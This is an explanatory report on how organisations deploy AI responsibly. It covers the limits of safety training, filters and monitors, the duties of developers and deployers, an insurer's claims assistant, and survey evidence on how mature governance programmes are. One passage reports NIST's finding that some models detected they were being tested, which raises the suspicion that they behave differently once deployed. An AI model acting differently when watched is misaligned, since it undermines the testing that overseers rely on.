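# Deploying AI responsibly: the skills, governance and monitoring that organisations need beyond technical safety methods

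## What technical defences leave for organisations to do

Deploying an AI system means using it for real work, such as answering customers' questions or warning nurses that a patient may be getting worse. Deploying it responsibly means finding and reducing the risks of that use, and being accountable for the results when the system fails. An organisation's standing arrangements for doing this are its *responsible AI programme*.

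A *technical defence* is a safety measure that engineers build into or around a model, such as training it to decline dangerous requests or filtering its output. Each defence depends on decisions about a particular use, and the people who must make those decisions often work for a different organisation from the engineers. The *developer*, which EU law calls the provider, builds the model or system, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work or services.

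Suppose a home insurer pays a developer for access to a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The insurer uses it to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about claims, such as which documents to send, how far a claim has got, and which policy terms apply to burst pipes. If the model comes with its technical defences in place, what is left for the insurer to do?

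### The defences and what they assume

The first defence is safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples or ratings of good and bad answers until it reliably declines requests the developer considers harmful. This works best for uses the developer foresaw. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) notes in a 2026 article that people use general-purpose models for many tasks that nobody anticipated during development. For example, a developer that has trained a model to withhold instructions for making a weapon still cannot train it on a policy clause that an insurer has not written yet.

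A filter is a separate program that scores what users type or what the model writes, and blocks anything above a threshold. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on the setting. A filter tuned for a children's homework helper might block an insurance customer's description of burns from a kitchen fire, which a claims assistant has to be able to read. The filter would also let through a wrong deadline for filing a claim, because the error contains no offensive or dangerous words.

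Access limits restrict who can use a system and which data and tools it can reach. An organisation has to work out what the system is for before it can set them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, says in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). The OCC does not regulate insurers, but the same reasoning applies to them. An assistant that can approve a payment needs tighter limits than one that can only quote the policy, even if the second is more sophisticated.

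Before release, developers also test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call these tests valuable but inherently limited. Most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed. A test result therefore applies to the insurer's website only to the extent that the test resembled real use there.

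Many systems also have monitors, programs that check live traffic and raise an alert when something looks wrong. An alert is useful if somebody reads it and has the authority to act, but people who attended NIST's 2025 workshops on monitoring told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

Developers increasingly stack these defences so that one layer catches what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes progress on this layering, but also finds that attempts to get round the safeguards still succeed at a high rate. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and concludes that organisations need to search constantly for weaknesses and plan for quick recovery.

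These findings are about attackers, though, and better defences would help against them. The insurer also has to worry about an honest customer asking an ordinary question and getting a fluent, polite, wrong answer. No safeguard has failed in that case, because none was designed to prevent it.

### What the developer, the deployer and the adviser can see

The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, and it decides when to change or withdraw the model. But it may know very little about the insurer's customers. Developers learn how deployers use their models only if deployers collect that information and share it, a point Rao and colleagues take from earlier research on transparency. Activity logs may also contain personal data that the deployer cannot lawfully share without consent.

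The insurer has the reverse problem. It holds the claims files and complaints, knows that its older customers tend to telephone, and controls the assistant's instructions and whether the assistant runs. But it cannot inspect the model's training, and it may not know about all the AI its staff use. Staff who have an approved tool sometimes put work questions to another service through a personal account, which participants in the NIST workshops named as an obstacle to monitoring.

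An outside adviser might be a consultancy, an auditor, or an engineer on loan from the developer. Clients pay largely for advisers' experience, which often includes seeing the same kind of project go wrong elsewhere. But advisers see only what the client shows them, usually for the length of a contract. They can recommend a launch date or build the whole assistant, but unless the contract says otherwise, they will have left when it starts giving bad answers, and the insurer will have to deal with its customers without them.

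NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, notes that those in charge of one part of a system's life often lack full sight or control of the others, and that later decisions can undo good intentions at an earlier stage. In *Responsible AI*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) similarly write that when AI causes harm, responsibility is spread across data providers, developers, deployers and users, and may fall on none of them. How to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users remains unsettled in practice. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice reporting on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists this as future work.

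### The life of the insurer's assistant

The insurer must first decide whether to have an assistant for this at all. A clearer claims form might do more for customers at lower cost, and NIST advises organisations to consider workable alternatives without AI. Under its framework, an organisation first studies the setting, the users and the possible harms until it knows enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed. Suppose the insurer goes ahead, but only lets the assistant explain procedure and quote the policy, not predict whether a claim will succeed. Engineers can write a filter that enforces this limit, but they could not have worked out from the model what the limit should be.

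Next, the assistant needs an owner. The IT department runs the software, the compliance team knows the rules, and the claims department can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Any of the three could own the assistant, but unless the insurer chooses one, each may assume that another is monitoring it. The insurer picks the head of claims. NIST wants roles like this one to be documented and clear throughout the organisation, and executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. The appointment starts to matter when the assistant is saving money on the call centre but also making mistakes, because someone then has to weigh the savings against the mistakes and have the authority to enforce the decision.

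The next task is *local validation*, which means testing a purchased system on the deployer's own data, users and conditions before relying on it. Claims handlers collect real questions from old letters and emails, including misspelt ones and ones that combine two questions, and compare the assistant's answers with what an experienced colleague would have said. Software can do much of the counting, but it can't rank the errors until someone at the insurer has explained that a wrong telephone number is a nuisance, while a wrong deadline can make a customer lose the whole claim.

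The test results are good, except for policies that the insurer took over from a smaller company years ago, which are worded differently. The insurer could delay the launch, launch for everyone else while keeping those customers on the telephone line for now, or launch for everyone and have a person check the answers about the old policies. The test describes the weakness accurately, but the choice depends on how much risk the insurer will accept on behalf of its customers and how badly it wants the savings this year. It helps to include people who did not build the assistant in this decision, and NIST recommends involving internal experts from outside the development team, independent assessors, or both.

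After launch, the insurer has to decide what to record, who reads it, and how large a change should trigger a review. Some months later, it shortens the period its policies allow for reporting water damage. Nobody updates the documents the assistant draws on, so it keeps giving customers the old period. This is *drift*, a change in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy since the organisation tested it. Here the correct answer has changed although the software is the same as at launch. The filters don't flag the assistant's answers because they are courteous and on topic. Two customers complain, but their letters go to a complaints team that has never heard of the assistant's owner.

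A third customer trusts the assistant, reports a leak too late under the new rules, and has the claim refused. This is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. A *rollback*, the usual quick remedy of replacing the live version of a system with an earlier one, would not help here because the earlier version contains the same outdated wording. The insurer can switch the assistant off if it has settled who may do that. NIST calls for the responsibility for deactivating a misbehaving system to be assigned and understood in advance. The insurer then quickly has to decide whether to honour the late claim, how far back to search the logs for other customers who got the wrong date, and whether to write to them or wait for them to notice.

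The insurer will eventually have to retire the assistant, perhaps because the developer withdraws the underlying model. NIST includes decommissioning among the procedures an organisation should have ready, and for the insurer the hard part is mostly organisational. It must keep the old conversations for as long as a customer might dispute one. It must also send customers' questions elsewhere, and if it has spent three years shrinking its call centre, it may have few staff left who know the answers.

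### From one assistant to a programme

An insurer with one assistant could handle all this with a few sensible people and a shared document, but one with forty systems, some of them bought by departments without telling anyone, needs a *systematic programme*. This is a responsible AI programme that goes beyond policies and training to include governance, tools, testing, monitoring and changes in how people work. BCG breaks a mature programme into six elements.

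1. **Inventory and risk assessment.** The organisation lists every AI application it uses, with its purpose, the people and data it touches, and what could go wrong.
2. **Governance.** It sets policies, assigns responsibilities and opens channels for reporting. BCG suggests one senior executive at the head of a team from across the business, and warns that lawyers tend to think in terms of regulation while engineers think about models, so both need training before they can usefully talk.
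3. **Review scaled to risk.** Low-risk uses pass through a short review, which frees time for the dangerous ones and makes the reviewers less unpopular.
4. **Controls across the software life cycle.** Checks on data quality, technical performance and legal compliance run from first concept to live use, along with continuing training for users.
5. **Testing and evaluation.** Automated tests flag possible anomalies, and human reviewers judge the context and the subtleties.
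6. **Monitoring and response planning.** The organisation watches live systems, makes it easy to report problems, and prepares in advance how it will correct them and whom it will tell.

BCG sells advice on such programmes, and the article recommends two of its own testing tools, so the list is best read as an experienced seller's description of the work. But it closely matches the public frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is being revised, has four functions: *govern* (set up policies, roles and culture), *map* (establish the setting and possible harms), *measure* (test for and track those harms) and *manage* (decide on a response and carry it out). NIST applies *govern* across the whole organisation and the other three to particular systems and stages. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies,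 objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. BCG's list, the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standard line up roughly as follows.

| Element of a programme | AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk assessment | Govern (inventory), map | AI risk assessment; AI system impact assessment |
| Governance | Govern | Leadership; AI policy; roles and authorities |
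| Review scaled to risk | Govern (risk tolerance), manage (priorities) | AI risk treatment |
| Life-cycle controls | All four functions | Operational planning and control; planning of changes |
| Testing and evaluation | Measure | Measurement, analysis and evaluation |
| Monitoring and response | Measure, manage | Monitoring; nonconformity and corrective action |

The differences between the frameworks are minor. The NIST framework explicitly covers the go/no-go decision and the retirement of a system, while BCG's list has no separate element for either. ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses on internal audit and regular management review, which make the organisation check whether its own procedures work.

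The standard also differs in what it examines. ISO describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, through a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Outside firms certify organisations against it. The audit firm Sensiba explains in *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?* that the first stage of an audit covers an organisation's documented policies and procedures and how well it understands the requirements. A well-run management system should make mistakes like the outdated deadline rarer and shorter-lived. But the certificate is evidence about the insurer's procedures, and a certified insurer's assistant could still give a customer with a leaking pipe the wrong date.

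## How many organisations run systematic programmes: the surveys

Most large organisations now tell researchers that they have a responsible AI programme. Far fewer have a systematic one, with testing and monitoring as well as policies and training. Estimates of the share that do range from under 1% to about a third, and much of the variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

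### A programme, a mature programme and a plan for one

In 2025 BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries and 29 industries. Of these, 85% said their organisations were implementing responsible AI, up from 52% in 2022. Only 25% had what BCG calls a fully mature framework, up from 16% in 2022.

BCG also sorted organisations by their approach. Nearly a quarter were rolling out basics such as policies and training as fast as they could. Another 30% were investing in governance, tools and monitoring first, even if that meant reaching the whole company later. The 30% figure describes the approach an organisation chose, not how complete its programme is today. A company that recently chose this approach may be years away from joining the 25% with mature programmes, while one that started with the basics may already be among them. The two groups overlap to an unknown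 extent, so the five-point difference between them is not meaningful.

The programmes are probably immature partly because they are new. Nearly a third were less than a year old, and another 40% were between one and three years old.

BCG asked who was mainly holding the organisation to account for its use of AI, and 87% named someone internal while 7.5% named external regulators. BCG takes this to mean that the pressure comes from inside. However, BCG counts customer feedback as internal, and a board may be asking questions because its lawyers have warned it about a new law. Companies that publicly name a framework they follow often cite the law. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of almost 3,000 companies by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, found that 53% of those naming any framework cited the EU AI Act, although nearly half of them operate outside the EU.

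### Whether the mature share is growing

The share of organisations in the top group, which BCG and the journal call "Leaders", rose from 16% to 29% in 2023 (BCG, 2023), then fell to 25%. Two years before the 2023 survey, *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity?* (Mills, Duranton and colleagues) had put 21% of large organisations in the top group of a similar BCG scheme. The full sequence is therefore 21%, 16%, 29%, 25%.

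Different people answered each time, as BCG pointed out in a 2023 footnote. Even between two random samples of this size, a drop from 29% to 25% would only just exceed what chance produces. The method used to identify Leaders makes the percentage less stable still. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, sorted the answers into three groups using k-means, a clustering algorithm that puts similar cases together. They based the groups on the scale of each programme (how much of the enterprise it reached) and its scope (what it included), and called the most mature group Leaders. This method sets no fixed threshold. The boundary of the top group depends on everyone else in the sample, so a company could do exactly the same things two years running and be classed as a Leader in only one of them.

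The baseline is also uncertain. BCG (2022) classed 16% of organisations as Leaders, but the same announcement reported that 25% had "comprehensive" programmes. If 25% is the baseline, the mature share has not changed. The announcement also reported that 52% of organisations had a programme and that 79% of those described it as limited in scale and scope, which leaves about 11% of organisations with a programme they did not describe as limited.

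McKinsey, another consultancy, also reports improvement. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives an average maturity score of 2.3 in a four-level model, up from 2.0 a year earlier. But the earlier score, from McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, was based on more than 750 leaders and four dimensions of maturity. The new one is based on about 500 organisations and adds a fifth dimension, the control of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions). Agent controls were among the weaker dimensions and probably lowered the average, so the older dimensions may have improved slightly more than the overall score suggests. Alternatively, the score may be higher because the smaller sample contains more advanced organisations.

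The growth in programmes of any kind, from 52% to 85%, is too large for a change of sample to explain easily. The surveys do not establish a trend for mature programmes.

### How the researchers gathered their figures

In December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people with direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. It scored their answers on strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and agent controls. Only about a third of organisations reached level three or higher in strategy, governance or agent controls. Nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to doing better, up from about half the year before.

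The most fully documented survey was run by Stanford University and Accenture, a consultancy that also paid for it. *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, by Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, was published at the 2025 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing and reports complete answers from 1,000 organisations, collected in February and March 2024. Respondents had to be top executives with knowledge of their company's decisions on responsible AI, and each company needed annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The survey also focused on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years. Companies that had never considered responsible AI were therefore unlikely to be included, so the results probably overstate how much large companies in general are doing.

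Reuel and colleagues gave each organisation two scores out of 100. *Organisational* maturity covers areas such as governance, risk management, purchasing, training and support from senior leaders. For each area, the executive picked the description that fitted best, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the researchers averaged the points. *Operational* maturity covers measures applied to actual systems, such as bias mitigation or red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). The researchers asked only about measures for risks the executive had already called relevant. A measure earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise.

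On the organisational scale, 63.4% of companies were at the fourth of five levels and 8.9% at the fifth. On the operational scale, 6.0% were at the fourth level, 0.8% were at the fifth and 7% scored zero. No company reached the top level on both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that execution lags behind planning, which is very likely true, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. A half-finished rollout earns partial credit on the organisational scale but none on the operational one. The operational score can also penalise diligence, because companies whose executives recognise more risks are assessed on more measures. This may partly explain why companies with more relevant risks had lower operational scores.

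The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), produced by the Australian market research firm Fifth Quadrant and sponsored by the Australian government, is based on a 15-minute online survey of 418 people who make or influence AI strategy. Their organisations had at least 20 employees, so this is one of the few surveys to reach smaller companies. Respondents went through a checklist of 45 practices, and their organisation earned two points for each practice it had in place, one for each it planned and none for the rest. After an adjustment to give five groups of practices equal weight, the average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024. Fifth Quadrant classed the 12% of organisations that scored at least 70 as "leading".

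The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO relied mainly on public documents from 2,972 companies, including annual reports, privacy policies and web pages on AI. They had a language model fill in a questionnaire for each company, with instructions to record an answer only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The researchers chose mostly large companies, giving more weight to industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights.

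By this method, 43.7% of companies have an AI strategy and 40% have oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 2.7% report a formal register of their AI models. The approach largely avoids the flattering answers that companies may give in surveys, but it can find only what they publish. Companies have good reasons to tell investors about a board committee but few to publish an inventory of software, so 2.7% is likely to be a large undercount of those that keep a register. Thomson Reuters and UNESCO's study found that 72% of companies *do not report* any AI impact assessment (a study of whom a system might harm and how), but a later summary by Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, mistakenly gave this as the share that *conduct* none.

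### One retailer, several verdicts

Suppose a furniture retailer with annual sales of $2 billion uses AI to forecast demand and to answer customers' questions online. It has published principles, given every employee an hour of training and formed a committee that reports to the board. It lists its AI systems in a spreadsheet. Its executives have named several risks, and twelve safeguards would address them. One safeguard, a control on who can see customer data, is in place across the company. The company is piloting the other eleven or has rolled them out to some departments.

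In the BCG survey, this company counts among the 85% that are implementing responsible AI, but probably not among the 25% that are fully mature. If its head of risk has just persuaded it to build proper testing tools before expanding the programme, it also counts among the 30% that put depth first.

The retailer would get very different grades on Reuel and colleagues' two scales. If the executive's answers on governance and training average 75 points, the retailer is at the fourth organisational level, "managed", along with most of the sample. On the operational scale, one of the twelve safeguards scores 100 and the others score 0. The average of 8.3 puts the retailer at the lowest level, officially described as not mitigating identified risks in its systems.

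If the retailer were Australian, its plans would add substantially to its Fifth Quadrant score. Suppose it has adopted 12 of Fifth Quadrant's 45 practices, spread evenly across the groups, and intends to adopt the other 33. It earns 57 of 90 possible points, or about 63 out of 100, which places it in the "implementing" group that Fifth Quadrant describes as having solid frameworks. If a new chief executive then cancels the plans, the score drops to about 27, although the company's systems have not changed. A company that had adopted none of the practices but planned to adopt them all would score 50, just enough for the "implementing" group.

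Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO would find the retailer's strategy and committee in its annual report. They would not find the spreadsheet, so they would count the retailer among the 97.3% of companies with no public evidence of a register.

| Survey | Evidence | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2025 | 1,221 respondents | Implementing responsible AI | 85% |
| BCG, 2025 | The same | Fully mature framework | 25% |
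| McKinsey, 2025–26 | About 500 organisations; specialists and decision-makers | Level three or higher in strategy, governance or agent controls | About a third |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | 1,000 large companies; top executives | Top level, organisational | 8.9% |
| Reuel and colleagues, 2024 | The same | Top level, operational | 0.8% |
| Fifth Quadrant, 2025 | 418 Australian organisations; AI decision-makers | Score of 70 or more out of 100 | 12% |
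| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026 | Mainly public documents of 2,972 companies | Reported policy on human oversight | 12.4% |

The share of companies that "do responsible AI" in these surveys depends on how the term is defined. The evidence suggests that a minority of large organisations, probably a quarter or fewer, run a systematic programme as this field usually describes it, with working controls on live systems.

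### Which parts are missing

BCG found that organisations were building policies and training quickly while often leaving testing and evaluation underdeveloped or absent. Fifth Quadrant's data show the same pattern. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes a later round in which nearly 250 organisations assessed themselves with an online version of the index. The most common practice was engaging business leaders on responsible AI, at 53%, and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting drift and unintended consequences once a system was live, and 21% offered any recourse to members of the public whom a system had harmed. These figures simply count the organisations with each practice in place, so they are not affected by the unequal scoring that widens the gap in Reuel and colleagues' results.

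McKinsey's survey found nearly the reverse, with strategy, governance and agent controls trailing data, technology and risk management. McKinsey concludes that organisations are struggling to keep their oversight structures in step with technical capability.

The disagreement may come partly from the categories. A company can score well on "data and technology" because it has clean data and good security, without measuring how its chatbot behaves from week to week. Appointing a committee is also much easier than developing a mature governance process. The checklist evidence seems stronger on whether committees are more common than checks on live systems, because the checklists cover specific practices. Governance may still be weak even where committees exist. Of the 836 companies for which Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found some kind of impact assessment, only 28.7% also publicly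 reported a policy on human oversight.

Many organisations also leave the job to their suppliers. In the 2023 survey, 53% of organisations used only AI tools made by others, and a fifth of those using such tools did not evaluate the tools' risks. Reuel and colleagues found that 88% of companies thought the developers of the underlying models were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. But those developers cannot do each company's local validation.

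### Can organisations grade themselves?

Surveys that ask only whether businesses agree with responsible AI practices can greatly overstate how many follow them. In 2024, Fifth Quadrant showed Australian businesses a set of statements about responsible AI. According to Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024), 78% agreed with the statements, but only 29% had put the practices into effect.

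Mills and colleagues tested self-ratings in 2021. They asked managers and executives at 1,034 large organisations to describe their overall progress by choosing one of four options, and 35% chose "fully implemented". The same people then answered 21 detailed questions. Of those who had claimed full implementation, 54% were less far along than they thought. The claim held up for about 16% of the whole sample, so the single broad question gave a figure for full implementation about twice as high as the detailed questions did.

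Fifth Quadrant's later round does little to contradict this, although Fifth Quadrant concludes from it that organisations are not overstating their progress. Organisations rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 on average, which Fifth Quadrant considers close to their measured maturity of 44 out of 100. On the same scale, however, the self-rating is 59, which is 15 points higher. The two scores measure slightly different things, so the gap proves little, but they hardly show that organisations see themselves accurately. These organisations had also chosen to use a self-assessment tool, which suggests some willingness to hear bad news. The announcement of the main index a year earlier, reproduced in *Responsible AI Index 2025 Released* (2025), had said that many organisations overestimate their maturity.

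For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, the advisory firm Grant Thornton asked 950 senior US business leaders in February and March 2026 how confident they were of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Of these, 78% lacked strong confidence. The question is useful because it makes respondents consider having to show documents to an outsider. The remaining 22% is close to BCG's 25% for fully mature programmes, which is mildly reassuring given how different the two surveys are.

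Confidence of passing an audit is still a self-rating, and nobody audited these organisations. Among those that had fully integrated AI into their work, 74% were very confident of passing, against 7% of those still running pilots. Grant Thornton confuses confidence with results when it claims that the first group is ten times more likely to pass. The 78% presumably also includes people who were fairly confident, along with those who expected to fail.

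In the same survey, answers varied with the respondent's role. Chief information and technology officers were five times more likely than chief operating officers to say that the workforce was fully ready for AI. Regulatory uncertainty about AI agents worried 54% of the operating officers and 20% of the information and technology officers. In most of these surveys, one person answers for the whole organisation, and often that person helped to build the programme.

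Incident figures have a similar weakness. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident, whereas nearly a quarter of those in the 2022 BCG survey reported an AI failure. Some of the difference arises because the BCG question also counted lapses in technical performance. Organisations also have to notice a failure before they can report it, so a company that reports no incidents may have missed them. In the 2023 survey, 51% of organisations that used seven methods to evaluate tools from outside suppliers uncovered lapses, compared with 24% of those that used three.

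McKinsey also reports that almost 60% of respondents whose organisations had an incident rated the response as satisfactory or worse. Only about 40 organisations (8% of 500) had an incident, so this amounts to roughly two dozen answers, some of which were "satisfactory".

Nearly all the organisations behind these surveys have a commercial interest in the results. BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Grant Thornton advise companies on AI, so a finding that most companies are immature suggests that they have many potential clients. Steven Mills, a co-author of both the 2021 and the 2022 studies, is a BCG partner who helps clients build responsible AI programmes, according to the biographical notes by Renieris and colleagues. Sponsors are more likely to influence where the line between mature and immature is drawn, and which comparison becomes the headline, than to alter the counts. Accenture, for example,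 tells clients that "no company is fully mature today". It bases this on a survey in which none of 1,000 companies reached the top band on two scales, one of which gives no credit for partial work.

Respondents have reasons to make their programmes sound better than they are. Reuel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their survey, and add that people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. The sponsors' interest and the respondents' vanity bias the results in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

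### Do the programmes pay off?

BCG reports that leaders in responsible AI are twice as likely as other organisations to see business benefits from their efforts. McKinsey reports that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly through a dedicated AI governance role or an audit or ethics team, have an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those where no function is clearly accountable. It also finds that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI are far more likely to see a material benefit from AI, including an effect on operating profit of more than 5%.

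These are correlations from surveys that questioned each organisation once, and companies with mature programmes differ from the rest in other ways. In Fifth Quadrant's leading group, 46% of organisations had at least 1,000 employees, compared with 24% in the lowest group. Among those already using AI, 42% of the leading group had done so for four years or more, compared with 12% of the lowest. Leading organisations used six AI technologies on average, and those in the lowest group used two. According to the announcement of the index, leaders get up to three times greater operational and innovation benefits. But a large company that has used AI for years and has six technologies would probably report more benefits than a newcomer with two, even if neither had a programme.

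Some companies may also have a programme because they already earn enough from AI to fund a governance team. In the 2022 survey, 77% of Leaders committed material resources to responsible AI, compared with 39% of the others. Few companies can spend $25 million on responsible AI unless they are very large.

Reported benefits are also hard to interpret, because the same person usually describes both the programme and its results, and someone who is generous about one is likely to be generous about the other. PwC (2025) published a chart of "business outcomes enabled by Responsible AI", including better returns on investment. But PwC had asked 310 US business leaders what they thought were the biggest benefits organizations *can* gain. Their answers are opinions about what is possible, which they could have given even if their company had no programme.

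Grant Thornton's comparison has a different flaw, which is that it grouped organisations by how much they used AI. It found that 58% of those with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from AI, compared with 15% of those still piloting it, and concluded that governance delivers performance. But companies that use AI everywhere have had more chances to earn money from it than companies with a few trials, whatever their governance. The report also describes its groups as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey", which a single survey cannot show. *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* (Recamara, 2026) quotes a more careful statement from Tom Puthiyamadam, who runs the firm's advisory business, that governance is "correlated with" stronger outcomes.

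Correlations like these can change sign between surveys. In 2023, organisations whose use of AI fell under existing general regulations included more Leaders than those without such rules. A year later, Reuel and colleagues found that greater regulatory exposure was associated with lower maturity on both of their scales. The two surveys defined exposure and maturity differently, and either result alone could have seemed to support a firm conclusion about regulation.

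The surveys provide weak evidence against the fear that responsible AI programmes stop companies from getting anything useful out of AI. Companies with the most developed programmes report more benefits, whereas one would expect them to complain if the programmes were a heavy burden. Only 13.4% of the executives surveyed by Reuel and colleagues said that responsible AI was slowing innovation and time to market.

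McKinsey's result on ownership is probably the most useful in practice. Part of it may be circular, since governance is one of the five dimensions in the maturity score and having someone in charge would naturally raise it. Still, the gap of 0.8 is more than twice the average improvement McKinsey measured over a year, and naming an owner costs far less than $25 million. An owner would also plausibly help, because there would be someone to receive complaints and test results. To show that owners cause better programmes, researchers would have to follow organisations before and after they appointed one, compare them with similar organisations that did not, and check incident records as well as managers' impressions.

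Such a study would also have to ask what the owner is allowed to do. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026), an academic survey of 351 organisations, classified the most senior AI governance role by its authority, from the power to approve or veto systems down to a purely symbolic position. Formal roles were often missing, and those that existed often lacked authority and resources. The researchers recruited partly by asking respondents to forward the questionnaire, so their sample cannot show how common this is in general. The finding is still a reason for caution about the 2.6. If the furniture retailer gives its head of risk a new title but no power to stop a launch, its score may well rise before its governance improves.

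## Why safety tools go unused or misused inside companies: a review of 161 studies

The surveys measure how common testing and monitoring are, but they reveal little about why so many companies with policies and committees do without them. Other researchers have spent years asking the people who do the work, such as engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 of these studies. The review found that companies have more specialists, tools and procedures for responsible AI than in 2019, but that staff often lack the knowledge or time to use the tools well.

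### Where the evidence comes from

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched databases in computer science and other fields by keyword, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. A paper qualified if it was peer-reviewed, appeared between 2018 and August 2025, and reported research with people who work on AI in industry. The review came out in August 2026. Most of the studies concern predictive models, which score or classify cases, so they are less useful for understanding chatbots and agents.

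Most of the papers (106 of 161) used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and only two reported controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning how things go wrong inside a company, but not for measuring how often they do or whether a remedy works. A problem reported in more than 120 papers is evidently one that researchers hear about often, but it may not affect three-quarters of companies.

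The participants are also mostly Western. About 80% of the papers included people from the United States, and only nine included people from Asia. (Elsewhere the review gives the American share of studies as 38%, without explaining the difference.) This matters because attitudes vary by country. In one reviewed study, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions.

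Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria for inclusion. Microsoft originally developed Fairlearn, one of the tools that appear most often in this research. The findings about such tools are mostly unflattering, so the review shows little sign of promoting them. It is more likely that the reviewers, having built careers on responsible AI, lean towards concluding that companies should spend more on it.

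### From improvised checks to routine ones

Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers that they had never considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work. Teams that did test for bias usually acted after bad publicity or because one employee cared, and some found problems only by accident. Documentation was patchy, and people who inherited a model often could not work out why a colleague had built it that way.

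Since 2023, researchers have found more established practices. Some companies employ responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Specialists follow set procedures for *fairness testing*, which checks whether a system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people. Some teams start this while still deciding what the system should predict. German practitioners described formal requirements from regulators, clients and their own risk managers to explain a model's decisions. A few companies have made documentation part of employees' performance targets.

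The best evidence that attitudes have changed comes from a study that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw AI ethics being taken more seriously. Most of the other comparisons are between different people at different companies. Some recent studies also recruited fairness specialists, who are bound to report that their companies test for fairness. Companies probably are taking AI ethics more seriously, since BCG's surveys also show rapid growth in programmes, but we can't tell from the interviews how much the typical company has changed.

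### Running every metric in the toolkit

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners, including those responsible for this work, lack the expertise to do it well. McKinsey's survey pointed to the same gap. The problem is clearest with *fairness toolkits*, free software packages that measure bias in a model and offer ways to reduce it. IBM's toolkit, AIF360, contains more than 70 measures, which can give conflicting results.

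Suppose a hospital wants a nurse to visit discharged patients who are likely to be readmitted within 30 days. It tests a model on old records from two groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 150 | 90 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 20% | 20% |
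| Share of readmitted patients flagged | 50% | 90% |

One common measure, statistical parity, compares the share of each group that the model flags. Here the difference is zero, a perfect score. Another, equal opportunity, compares the share flagged among patients who were readmitted, and here the difference is 40 percentage points. Half of the group A patients who needed a visit would miss out, against a tenth of those in group B. Equal opportunity is clearly more relevant for a scheme meant to reach people before they fall ill again. But the software calculates both measures and has no information about the purpose of the visits, so an analyst can follow the instructions, run every measure, report the perfect score and approve a bad model.

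Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, saw much the same behaviour when they gave 30 practitioners a task based on hospital readmissions. Twelve applied every available measure without considering what it meant, and called the model satisfactory once certain values, often chosen arbitrarily, came out well. Six of the ten people new to fairness did this, compared with two of the eleven most experienced. The later review describes these practitioners as trying to justify their models falsely, which is harsher than the original account, and most of them seem to have been confused rather than dishonest.

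The toolkits also did some good. The newcomers hardly thought about fairness until the researchers introduced a toolkit, after which they discussed who might lose out and how different measures conflicted. But some gave more credit to the interviewer's questions than to the software, so part of the improvement may have come from having someone to talk to.

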